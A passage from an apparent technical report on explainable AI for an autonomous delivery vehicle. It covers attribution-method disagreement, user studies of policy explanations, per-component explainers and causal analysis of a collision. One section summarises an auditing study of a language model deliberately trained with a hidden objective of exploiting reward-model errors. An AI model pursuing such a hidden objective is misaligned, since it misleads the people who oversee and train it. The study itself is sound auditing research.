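| Signed rank agreement | It has the same rank and direction | 0 of 3 |

The other two measures compare how the two methods order a set of features that the user chooses. One is an ordinary rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

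The conflict about direction is the most serious one for the maintenance engineer, because the methods give opposite results on whether the boxes caused the error. In the engineer's earlier test, painting over the boxes raised the person score, which supports method A.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six attribution methods and four datasets. On data about criminal defendants, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several of a neural network's predictions. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features and the model's complexity.

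Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many slightly altered copies of an input. Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value. But the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, probably because plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change, while the other two also take into account how large the input is. Much of the disagreement in the study may therefore have arisen because the methods measure different things.

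The results for images are harder to interpret. LIME and KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored regions of an image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when both scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on the size of the image parts, but the methods also differed between the two comparisons.

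In a separate online study, 25 participants each saw five pairs of explanations and, if they noticed a disagreement, said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had a better theory or a more recent publication, that its result matched the participant's intuition, or that it suited tabular data. None of these reasons shows that the explanation was correct in that case.

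According to the study's summary, 86 per cent of responses involved arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution. That figure comes from only 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, but the responses show no sign of an accepted procedure.

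### Finding the cause of a disagreement

More recent research has concentrated on why explanations disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods make the same choices about what a missing feature means and what to compare the input with. It recommends checking the following before reporting a real conflict:

1. Both methods explain the same output and divide the input in the same way. A map for "person" and a map for "light debris" should differ.
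2. Both treat missing features in the same way and use the same baseline, the input that serves as the point of comparison.
3. Neither result would change much if the explainer used more samples.

If all these conditions hold and the results still differ, the disagreement is substantive.

A simple function shows how a mismatch in the second condition can produce an apparent conflict. Suppose that a score depends on one feature x, where

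score = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ

The score rises quickly at first and then levels off. At x = 1, the gradient is 5e⁻⁵, or about 0.034, which makes the feature look unimportant. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients between a baseline of 0 and the actual value of 1 and gives about 0.993, nearly the whole score. Both figures are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in x, while Integrated Gradients measures how much the score would fall if x were 0. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if the feature were absent should use the larger figure, provided that 0 represents its absence.

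The right baseline is less obvious for an image. A zero baseline is usually a black image, and black pixels could resemble a dark object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work in which changing the baseline reversed the direction of most features' attributions. It recommends a blurred or average image for most purposes. Any reported result should state the baseline, because changing it changes the question the attributions answer.

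*GRANITE* (2026) looks for groups of inputs within which different explanations agree. It attributes disagreement to how methods mask features and treat interactions, in which one feature's effect depends on another. Even a feature with a simple, separate effect can receive different attributions if it correlates with other features. For the delivery vehicle's detector, explanations might agree on pedestrians who carry nothing and disagree on those with loads. An average over all pedestrians would then hide the disagreement where it matters most.

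Attributions can also disagree because they come from different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictive behaviour could have substantially different attributions. Models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, agreed much more than models of different types. This matters when an attribution for a surrogate model is used to check one for the original network, because the two may differ even if each is faithful to its own model.

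When two methods explain the same quantity but conflict, the engineer needs to test them on a case with a known answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that disagreement between methods makes reliable evaluation necessary, and it applies unit tests, small tests of specific behaviours, to explanation methods. For the delivery vehicle, an engineer could write a short program that uses the camera and lidar according to a known rule and check whether each method gives the right attributions. Failing this test would be a good reason to reject a method, although a method that passes might still not work on the real detector.

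### When averaging reduces error

Averaging helps if the results estimate the same quantity and their errors partly cancel. Repeated runs of D-RISE on one image estimate the same quantity. Each run uses different random masks, so one run may give a region too high a value and another too low.

If n results have errors of the same typical size σ and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, then:

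typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If one run has a typical error of 0.10 and the errors are independent, averaging four runs reduces it to 0.05. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four runs reduces it only to 0.079, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.071. These calculations cover only random errors. If every masked image makes the detector respond in the same unnatural way, averaging makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error this causes.

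SmoothGrad also averages many estimates of the same kind, which makes its map more stable. But if the copies of the image are heavily altered, the map describes the network's behaviour over a wider range of images and is less specific to the original.

Averaging the outputs of different methods is hard to justify. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. LIME reports the coefficients of a simple model, whereas Shapley values divide up an output. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 does not make them measure the same thing.

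### When agreement is misleading

Agreement between methods is evidence of faithfulness only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a paper about detecting floods in radar images, treats strong disagreement as a sign that further checks are needed, but adds that methods can agree closely and all be wrong.

Suppose an image has five regions and two methods each identify the most important one correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other four regions, both are right in 64 per cent of cases and both pick the same wrong region in only 1 per cent, so when they agree they are right about 98 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, their agreement adds nothing, because they agree every time and are still right only 80 per cent of the time.

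Explanation methods often share sources of error. LIME and KernelSHAP, which agreed well on images, both work by hiding parts of the image. If the detector responds strangely to hidden regions, both may give the same wrong answer. Two recordings of the same pedestrian, one with boxes and one without, would be a better check on either method because they have different weaknesses from methods that hide regions.

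Developers can train a model so that different explanation methods agree more closely. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this agreement part of the training objective and lets the developer control how much it counts. This may suit a developer who wants consistent explanations, but when a model has been trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

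### What people learn from two explanations

Two faithful explanations may still confuse a person who receives both. Several groups have tested combinations of explanations on people who had to work out how a learned policy makes decisions. The explanations included heat maps, reward bars (which show the policy's predicted rewards by type), and important situations selected by the HIGHLIGHTS method.

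For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. They watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four targets at each of 14 decisions. One group saw heat maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each decision, participants predicted the program's choice before seeing the explanation. At the end they described how the program worked, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

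Only the group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). This does not show that both explanations were necessary, because Anderson and colleagues did not report comparing the combination directly with either explanation alone. When they compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for heat maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086).

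The participants' comments suggest that they learned different things from the two explanations. Eight people noticed that the program predicted penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Fifteen noticed that the program behaved differently when it was close to destruction, and ten of them had seen heat maps. The second result is weak, since about half of all participants saw heat maps.

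Combining the explanations did not consistently improve predictions. For three of the decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. Some participants tried to take everything into account when a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy, would have given the right answer. Having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

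Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, added heat maps to videos of policies playing Pac-Man. They divided 133 participants into four groups, which saw either typical situations or situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, with or without heat maps. Participants identified the objects that mattered most to each policy, described its strategy, and chose the better of two policies.

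Participants who saw videos of situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS were significantly better at identifying the important objects. The heat maps produced no significant improvement on any task, although participants who saw them with HIGHLIGHTS tended to give better descriptions of strategy. Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps were hard to follow in a video and hard for non-experts to interpret.

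Septon and colleagues then replaced the heat maps with reward bars. After exclusions, 127 people took part in a simulated driving study and 159 in a Pac-Man study. They had to work out which of two rewards, such as those for driving fast or changing lanes, a policy prioritized. In both studies, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS situations with reward bars did significantly better than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos alone.

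The gain came mainly from the reward bars. People who saw the bars for randomly selected situations did about as well overall as people who saw them for HIGHLIGHTS situations. Combining the bars with HIGHLIGHTS may have helped when two priorities were close. For one driving policy, participants who saw this combination answered correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who saw bars with random situations, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably.

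Amitai and colleagues provide better evidence for a combination. They tested reward bars together with videos of what would have happened after a different action. In their first study, 115 participants each saw one kind of explanation. Those who saw both bars and videos correctly identified 64 per cent of the policies' preferences, compared with 45 per cent for bars alone and 42 per cent for videos alone. In a second study, 49 people used all three versions and scored 63 per cent with both, 48 per cent with bars and 40 per cent with videos. These participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but it could not explain the first study's result.

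| Study | Combination | Result against the first explanation alone | Result against the second explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Heat maps and reward bars | No direct test reported | No direct test reported |
| Huber and colleagues | HIGHLIGHTS and heat maps | No significant gain | Better at identifying important objects |
| Septon and colleagues | HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars | Significantly better | No significant overall difference |
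| Amitai and colleagues | Videos of alternative outcomes and reward bars | Significantly better | Significantly better |

The results differ partly because the tasks differ. Participants in Septon and colleagues' studies had to identify a policy's priorities, which reward bars show almost directly. A heat map shows which parts of the policy's input mattered, but the viewer has to guess how they affected the action. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use such maps for learned policies and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using the maps to suggest ideas to test later.

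The studies also presented their explanations differently. Huber and colleagues placed heat maps over videos, while Septon and colleagues showed reward bars next to still images. Septon's groups without bars saw videos, so the format could explain some of the difference between groups. The videos and bars that Amitai and colleagues combined complemented each other more clearly, because the videos showed the outcome of an alternative action and the bars showed why the policy had not chosen it.

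In Amitai and colleagues' second study, participants gave the most correct answers with the combination, but 53 per cent ranked it last, and some found it confusing. A manufacturer should therefore measure what people understand as well as what they like, and let them open a second explanation when they want it. The delivery vehicle's passenger is waiting for an answer of at most 40 words and should receive only one explanation, while the maintenance engineer has a working day and can use several.

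### Auditing a language model

In the user studies, researchers chose the explanations in advance. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) let teams of investigators choose their own methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. For example, they included training texts stating that reward models give higher grades to recipes containing chocolate, and the trained model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

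Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told its objective. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an outside customer would, and did not find it.

The successful teams combined methods that supplied different kinds of evidence. Conversations with the model revealed odd habits but not what connected them. Features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the model's internal values pointed to reward models and their errors. Searches of the training data found texts that described those errors, and these texts gave a common explanation for the habits.

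The exercise is encouraging, but it involved only four teams and one model. The successful teams received the parameters and the data together, so the result does not show which kind of access mattered more. The training texts also described the reward models' errors openly, so those errors were easier to find than an undocumented fault, such as a gap in the delivery vehicle's training images.

Access also limits what the manufacturer can learn about the delivery vehicle's detector. If a supplier lets the manufacturer run the detector but not see its training images, the manufacturer can use D-RISE and edited images to show that carried boxes lower the person score. More tests of this kind can't show how many people with boxes were in the training set, so access to the images would be more useful than another heat map.

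### A rule for adding a method

Before adding a method, the engineer should name either the question it answers or an error it could reveal in an existing answer. If the engineer can't name either, the method only adds work and another result to interpret. The engineer should also decide beforehand what to do with each possible result, because it is tempting to accept a result that agrees with the existing answer and explain away one that doesn't.

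After making a D-RISE map of the missed pedestrian, for example, the maintenance engineer might consider these additions:

| Possible addition | Question or error | How to use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Count training images of people carrying loads | Why might the detector respond to boxes in this way? | Report it separately from the map |
| Run D-RISE again with new random masks | The first run may have used too few masks | Average the maps if they differ only by random error |
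| Compare recordings with and without boxes | The masks themselves may have changed the detector's response | Withdraw the claim about the boxes if the person score stays the same |
| Apply another method with similar masks | No new question, and probably the same errors | Leave it out |

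## Joining explanations across components

Separate explainers can give three correct explanations of the delivery vehicle's contact with the pedestrian: the person score was below the detector's threshold, moving over scored worse than keeping the lane, and the brakes reached their limit. Anyone who asks "Why didn't you stop?" needs a single account that connects these facts, and an investigator must also find out which of them was a fault.

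Researchers have proposed several ways to produce such an account but have built few of them. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of systems meant to explain their own behaviour. It found that most of the approaches were only concepts and that the field had no standard for evaluating them.

### An explainer and a log for each component

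Winikoff's design puts one explainer per component behind a single interface. Each component also has its own event log, because components have to record different things. A component that follows driving rules must log the facts it used to select a rule, while a detector must log images and scores. Users can ask the interface about "the vehicle" without knowing how many parts it has. The interface keeps a model of what the user already knows and leaves that out of its answers.

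The interface has to send each question to an explainer that can answer it. Winikoff describes three options:

- **A fixed index** works if every component has its own set of actions. Questions about lane changes always go to the planner, for example.
- **Tags** help when several components can produce the same action. The system marks each action with the component that produced it.
- **Asking everyone** means sending the question to all the explainers. Those that cannot answer must be able to decline.

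These options work less well when several components share a decision. In Winikoff's example, the sensing component detects an obstacle but, because another car is close behind, does not brake. It passes the problem to a rule-based component, which rejects a lane change. A planner then selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. A tag that names only the planner would leave out the other two components' part in the decision.

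Winikoff therefore requires answers that a user can take apart. An answer consists of statements joined by words such as "and" or "but", and the user can select one statement and ask about it. If a statement depends on information from another component, it includes a reference to that component, which the interface uses to direct the next question. For the delivery vehicle, this could produce:

| Question | Explainer | Answer | Reference |
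|---|---|---|---|
| Why didn't the vehicle stop? | Controller | It braked at its limit, but only from 10 m, when the label changed to "person" | Detector |
| Why didn't it move over? | Planner | With the label "light debris", keeping the lane cost 4 and moving over cost 6 | Detector |
| Why was the label "light debris"? | Detector | The person score was 0.31 at 24 m, and the label "person" requires 0.50 | Images and scores in the detector's log |

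The controller's and planner's answers both refer to the detector's label for the same object. The interface can use this shared reference to join the answers and show that one wrong label delayed the braking and kept the vehicle in its lane.

This only works if the logs identify the inputs that each component used. If the planner's log contains the words "light debris" but no object number, an explainer cannot tell which of several detections the planner was responding to. The logs also need a common clock. At 8 m/s, the vehicle travels 80 cm in a tenth of a second, which is more than the extra 70 cm it needed to stop. A clock error of a tenth of a second could therefore make it look as though the controller had braked late.

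Errors also accumulate along a chain of answers. If three explainers are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three answers are right only about 86 per cent of the time. Winikoff suggests including a confidence level in answers, which would help users notice the weakest answer.

The proposal leaves several practical questions open, including what the interface should do when no explainer gives a meaningful answer or when several do. Winikoff presents these as challenges for other researchers and does not report a working system.

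### One model of the whole system

An alternative is to put all the explanatory knowledge in one place. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a process called MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain). The software monitors the system and its surroundings, and analyses the data to detect when somebody needs an explanation. It then builds the explanation from a central model of causes and effects, and puts it into a form that suits the recipient.

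Their example is a car that has to wait at roadworks although the road ahead looks clear. The central model can be a tree with "vehicle stops" at the top and possible reasons below it, such as an oncoming car in the narrow section or an approaching ambulance. Each reason has a condition that the software can check and a sentence to give the driver. More detailed reasons are further down the tree.

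Engineers can add such a tree to an existing system with few or no changes to its software, but they have to anticipate the possible events and reasons. A tree for the delivery vehicle could contain the condition "the label of an object changed from debris to person less than 10.7 m away", which would identify the cause. Without that branch, the explanation might be only "the brakes reached their limit". Blumreiter and colleagues suggest adding unexplained events to the model later, through machine learning or with the help of experts, but this would be too late for the passenger who asked.

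If each component has its own explainer, nobody has to foresee the whole chain of events, because the references connect the answers when somebody asks a question. A manufacturer could still use a tree for common questions and the separate explainers when no branch fits.

### What the logs need for "why not?" questions

When a user asks "Why did you brake?", the interface can look up the action, but it can't do this for "Why didn't you move over?" because an action that never happened has no tag or log entry. Winikoff points out that the software then has to determine how the missing action might have come about. Either the logs must contain the alternatives, or the explainers must be able to explore them with the components afterwards.

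To answer such questions from its logs alone, the delivery vehicle would have to record the following:

| Question | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Why not the label "person"? | Every candidate bounding box, its scores for all classes, and the thresholds |
| Why not move over? | The cost of each available manoeuvre, and the condition that ruled out each unavailable one |
| Why not brake harder? | The command, every limit in force, and which limits the command reached |

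Unavailable manoeuvres are easy to overlook. When the vehicle was 12 m from the person, the planner had no cost value for moving over because the manoeuvre needs 16 m. If the log listed only options with a cost, an explainer could not tell whether moving over was impossible at that moment or the planner lacked the manoeuvre altogether.

Exploring alternatives afterwards requires the original inputs and a working copy of each component. For example, Winikoff suggests presenting a stored image, and perhaps altered versions of it, to the component that failed to classify a pedestrian. Rerunning components can reduce how much data the log must hold, but relying on the log alone keeps the explainers separate from the driving software. Winikoff also cites a recording technique that stores only key information but still lets an engineer return to any point in a program's execution.

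Gyevnar (2024), in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, describes a system called CEMA that explores alternatives by simulation:

1. It returns the scene to a moment before the action in question and erases the action.
2. It simulates many ways in which the scene could have continued.
3. It measures which features of the scene occur together with the action, and ranks them as causes.

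CEMA ranks a slow car highly as a cause if the vehicle changes lanes in nearly every simulation with the slow car ahead and in almost none without it. CEMA identified correct and relevant causes in all four driving scenarios that Gyevnar tested, even when many irrelevant vehicles were present. In a study with 200 participants, its explanations did at least as well as human-written ones on correctness and relevance.

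For the delivery vehicle, the explainer would also have to vary perception's output, as it must when it reruns the planner. If every simulation started from the scene in the planner's log, all of them would contain light debris, and the explainer could not identify the "light debris" label as a cause.

An investigator must also be able to trust the logs. Winikoff mentions separate recording hardware and encryption as possible protections. Encryption mainly keeps a record secret, so the manufacturer should also give each record a digital fingerprint that depends on the record before it. An investigator could then detect a change to an old entry, provided that someone outside the company holds a copy of the latest fingerprint.

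### Components that check each other

Explanations can also be useful while the vehicle is driving. Gilpin, in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, describes an architecture in which subsystems give reasons for their outputs and the software uses these reasons to resolve conflicts. It has three stages:

1. Software turns each subsystem's data into a short symbolic description, such as "large moving object".
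2. A "reasonableness monitor" checks the description against common-sense rules. For example, a person can cross the street but a street light cannot.
3. A "synthesizer" compares the results. If they conflict, it decides which subsystem to trust by applying a list of priorities: passenger safety, perceived safety, comfort and efficiency, in that order.

Gilpin tested the method on a simulation of the 2018 accident in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the seconds before the impact, the vision system alternated between the labels "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object", while the lidar detected a large moving object. The monitor flagged the vision output as unreasonable because nothing connected the three labels except their location. The synthesizer relied on the lidar, discounted the vision system, and recommended veering and slowing down.

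The test covered a single accident with a known outcome, and Gilpin wrote the rules by hand, so it does not show how often the method would detect an unfamiliar fault or raise a false alarm. In the delivery case, the same kind of check could easily fail, because the detector did not alternate between labels and light debris is a reasonable thing to find on a road. The monitor would need a lidar measurement of the object's height and a further rule, for example that an object as tall as an adult cannot be light debris.

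The safety rule would need changes too. In Gilpin's version, an object is a threat only if it is moving, nearby and large, so a pedestrian who had stopped to adjust the boxes would not count as one. The four priorities also mention only passengers, although the accompanying discussion includes threats to pedestrians.

Gilpin acknowledges that several reasonable explanations may conflict, and suggests simulating the consequences of accepting each one. This would help a vehicle choose a safe action, but the safest assumption may not be true. The log should therefore keep the discounted reports as well as the accepted one, so an investigator can check the decision later.

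The reasons can also form part of an explanation for people. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) distinguishes internal explanations, which give the reasons for one subsystem's behaviour, from system-wide explanations, which link those reasons in a chain. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) presents a design in which the synthesizer produces an argument tree that a person can trace backwards and query for supporting reasons or counterfactuals.

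Kuznietsov and colleagues combine explanation and monitoring in a framework called SafeX. Every module has a monitor that checks its output. A central monitoring system collects the results, answers users' questions and provides safety feedback to the vehicle. If a monitor reports behaviour it cannot verify, a simpler, more readable function may take over from the neural network.

They outline two versions. In the first, perception, planning and control are all neural networks, and other methods explain or check them. A heat map shows what the detector responded to, a separate network checks for pedestrians using readable concepts, and a decision tree checks the planner's choices. In the second, the modules themselves are readable. For instance, the planner searches through named manoeuvres, and the controller uses a visible correction to keep its commands safe.

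A separate pedestrian check might have helped the delivery vehicle by recognising the legs below the boxes. But if its training images also included very few people with loads, it could have made the same mistake as the detector. Kuznietsov and colleagues compare their approach to layers of Swiss cheese, where one layer covers the holes in another, but this works only if the holes are in different places. They present SafeX as a concept without testing it, and they do not specify how to combine the modules' answers when a question concerns more than one module.

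### HEXAR on a home robot

*HEXAR*, published in January 2026, goes further by reporting a complete system on a physical robot and comparing it with two alternatives. The robot, a TIAGo, has a wheeled base and performs household tasks such as fetching objects and delivering messages. It has a task planner and four skills, each with an explainer of a different kind:

| Part of the robot | How its explainer works | Test scenarios |
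|---|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model receives the user's instruction, the plan and the status of each skill | 4 |
| Navigation | A language model reads filtered navigation logs with the help of example failures | 6 |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model calculates what would have changed the outcome | 8 |
| Speaking | A fixed text reports the only fault it covers, a timeout | 1 |
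| Recommending a pizza | LIME ranks the ingredients that led to the recommendation | 1 |

A selector chooses one of these explainers. If the latest plan was invalid or a skill reported a failure, it selects the explainer for the planner or the failed skill. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the user's question. The selector also passes the chosen explainer the task, the plan, the status of each skill and the relevant time period.

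The developers created 20 scenarios in which somebody might want an explanation. They blocked the robot's path, left it plugged into its charger, shortened time limits, and replaced correct plans with faulty ones. Two scenarios involved no fault, such as a user asking why the robot had recommended a particular pizza. The developers ran each scenario with three versions of the user's instruction, which gave 60 recordings. They then asked three questions about each one, which gave 180 explanations per system. Some questions were as vague as "What happened?", while others mentioned the task or the problem.

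One alternative ran all five explainers on every question and used a language model to merge their answers. The other gave all the logs and settings to a single language model. All three systems used the same model, phi4, which has 14 billion parameters and ran on a consumer graphics card.

Three of the paper's co-authors judged the explanations independently, in random order and without being told which system had produced them. For each explanation, they marked whether it contained the true cause and whether it contained anything false about the failure or the task. They disagreed on about 1 per cent of the judgements and settled those by majority vote.

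| Result | HEXAR | All explainers merged | One language model over all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation names the true cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Explanation contains a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Explanation names the true cause and contains nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Mean time | 1.73 s | 10.05 s | 7.86 s |

The two alternatives failed in different ways. About 25 per cent of the merged explanations named the true cause but added something false, compared with about 7 per cent of those from the single language model. The single model more often missed the cause.

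In one merged explanation, the robot correctly reported that it had not moved because it was charging. It then falsely added that its plan was wrong because it had skipped the kitchen. *HEXAR* attributes most of the merged system's errors to the planner's explainer, which found faults in correct plans when the problem was elsewhere.

This result is evidence against merging answers from explainers that answer every question. It is weaker evidence against Winikoff's version, in which an explainer can decline a question that does not concern its component. The developers did not test a merged system with that option, which might have prevented many of the false statements.

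The selector chose the correct explainer for 179 of the 180 questions. Its one error came in a scenario where the plan mistakenly left out a trip to the living room. The user's question, "Why didn't you go to the living room?", sounded like one about navigation, and the selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information.

### How far the HEXAR results apply

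The 180 explanations provide less evidence than 180 separate incidents would. Each recording appears three times with different questions, and the 60 recordings come from 20 scenarios. If an explainer handles a scenario's fault well, it will probably do so in all nine versions of that scenario. The reported significance tests compare individual explanations, so the differences may look more certain than they are.

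The mix of scenarios also affects the averages. Eight of the 20 concern asking a person for help, where the single language model performed worst and the causal model did much better. The single model was competitive on the robot's other four parts. With fewer questions about asking for help, HEXAR's overall advantage would probably have been smaller. A larger language model might also handle long logs better, and *HEXAR* lists a comparison of models as future work.

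The developers knew the cause in every scenario, usually because they had created it, which made accurate scoring possible. Real incidents can have several causes, or a cause that no explainer covers. Although the judges did not know which system had written an explanation, they had helped to develop HEXAR and may have recognised its style. The study involved one robot and no outside users, so it did not test whether people understood the explanations or acted on them correctly.

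HEXAR would meet only part of the passenger's requirement for the delivery vehicle. Its mean time to answer is well below the 5-second limit, although the mean does not show how many answers took longer. It named the true cause in more than the required 90 per cent of cases. But the requirement also forbids wrong causes, and about 13 of HEXAR's 180 explanations contained a false statement of some kind.

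The selector would also have trouble with the contact itself. Its first stage looks for a component that has reported a failure, but the detector reported none and output "light debris" as normal. In the second stage, the result would depend on the wording of the question. "Why didn't you stop?" would probably lead to the controller's explainer, and "Why didn't you drive around the person?" to the planner's. Each could give a correct answer about its own component without mentioning the detector.

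This version of HEXAR selects only one explainer, so it cannot combine findings from several components to identify a joint cause. The general framework lets the selector choose several explainers and merge their answers, and it lets one explainer call another, but the developers tested neither option on the robot. For the delivery vehicle, the selector should follow the references in the first answer back to the detector before the interface gives the passenger a reason.

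### One account of the contact

With the three logs joined, an engineer can calculate which changes would have prevented the contact. The following table compares three of them with the specification, assuming that the specification sets the debris penalty at 3 and requires the planner to choose the cheapest available manoeuvre:

| Change | Effect | Size of the change | Did the component meet its specification? |
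|---|---|---|---|
| The detector recognises the person at 20 m instead of 10 m | The vehicle can stop with more than 9 m to spare | 100% | No |
| The debris penalty is just above 5 instead of 3 | The planner moves over at 24 m | Just over 67% | Yes |
| The braking limit is 3.2 m/s² instead of 3.0 m/s² | The vehicle stops exactly where the person was | 7% | Yes |

An explainer that searched for the smallest change would select the brakes. However, only the detector breached its specification.

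The percentages are a poor guide to fault. Recognising the person at 10.7 m would have been just enough to prevent the contact, and that is also a change of about 7 per cent. Driving at 7.7 m/s instead of 8 m/s would have prevented it with a change of only 4 per cent, but nothing in the specification suggests that 8 m/s was too fast. To identify the fault, the engineer has to compare each component's record with what the specification required of it, because counterfactuals show only which changes would have helped.

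The counterfactuals are still useful for deciding what to improve. Stronger brakes would help with other late detections, though harder braking might injure a standing passenger. A higher debris penalty would make the vehicle steer around all light debris, which could create new risks in the next lane. The maintenance engineer has to consider these effects even though neither component caused the breach.

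The central finding of the investigator's report could therefore read:

> The detector was the first component to depart from its specification. It labelled the person "light debris" until the vehicle was 10 m away, although it should have recognised them by 20 m. Because of this label, the planner kept the lane and the controller started braking too late to stop. The planner and controller both met their specifications. If the detector had also met its specification, the vehicle would have stopped after 10.7 m. A higher debris penalty or a higher braking limit could also have prevented the contact, but the specification required neither.

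### When several conditions combine

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) describes joint causes more formally. It separates reproducing a failure from avoiding it, two aims that engineers often confuse. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of conditions that still produces the failure when all the others are absent. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of conditions whose removal from the original situation prevents the failure. A set is minimal if none of its conditions is superfluous, so a failure can have several explanations of either kind.

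In the main example, a simulated car crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Removing both does prevent it, so obstacles 1 and 3 together form a necessary explanation, although they would not cause the crash on their own.

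Yaacov and colleagues apply the definitions to objects around a vehicle and treat its software as a black box, but an engineer can also apply them to conditions inside the system. In the delivery case, the conditions are late recognition, a debris penalty of 3 and a braking limit of 3.0 m/s². Changing any one of them prevents the contact, so each is a necessary explanation by itself. The only sufficient explanation contains all three, because the contact happens only when they occur together.

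They also measure each condition's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of conditions in the smallest necessary explanation that includes that condition. All three conditions in the delivery case have a responsibility of 1, so the measure does not distinguish the detector's breach from the two settings that met the specification.

It becomes more useful when there are two faults. Suppose that the next lane had been occupied and worn brakes could provide only 1.5 m/s², half of what the specification required. The contact speeds would then have been:

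| Correction | Contact speed |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 m/s |
| Person recognised at 20 m | 2 m/s |
| Brakes restored to 3 m/s² | 2 m/s |
| Both | No contact |

If an engineer tested one correction at a time and recorded only whether there was contact, each test would still end in contact and appear to clear the component it corrected. The necessary explanation contains both faults, and each has a responsibility of one half. The engineer should therefore test combinations of corrections and also record the contact speed, which shows that each correction would have made the impact less severe.

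Testing every combination of three conditions is easy because there are only eight, but 20 conditions have more than a million combinations. Yaacov and colleagues shorten the search by trying random combinations first, then concentrating on the conditions that seem most responsible. For scenes with 15 obstacles on one type of narrow track, this took an average of 161 simulation runs, compared with 442 for a search that tried smaller sets before larger ones. The reduction was much smaller in some tests with a second simulator, such as 324 runs instead of 340 on a curved road with 19 obstacles.

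A contact can also happen when every component meets its specification. If the detector had only been required to recognise people by the time they were 10 m away, the joined logs would have shown no breach. The fault would then lie in the specifications, because the detector's limit would leave the controller less than the 10.7 m it needs to stop the vehicle from 8 m/s. An investigator who finds no breach should therefore check whether the components' requirements are compatible before concluding that nothing was at fault.

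## Selecting the set of methods and testing it

A manufacturer that knows which methods suit each component still has to decide which ones to install together. The set has to provide true answers to every required question in the time available. Published selection procedures can narrow the choice, but most rate methods in general, so the manufacturer also has to test the chosen set on its own system.

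### Choosing by question and audience

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) proposes a process in which designers collect users' questions and sort them into types such as "why", "how" and "what if". A guide lists suitable methods for each type. Designers later use the same questions to design and evaluate the explanations.

For the first step, Liao and colleagues provide a question bank with nine categories, updated from the one in *Questioning the AI* (2020). The bank draws on interviews with 20 designers of AI products who, as *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) points out, described their past experience with users' needs rather than one particular system. The bank also covers only supervised machine learning, so it suits the delivery vehicle's detector better than its planner or controller.

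A decision tree by Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, leads to a method through a series of choices. The user decides whether the explanation should be fixed or interactive, concern the data or the model, cover one decision or all of them, and come from a readable model or a post-hoc method. The last choice is the form of the answer. In their banking example, the tree leads to different methods for three people:

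- A loan officer who wants to check an approval receives similar past applications.
- A rejected applicant receives the features that would have to change.
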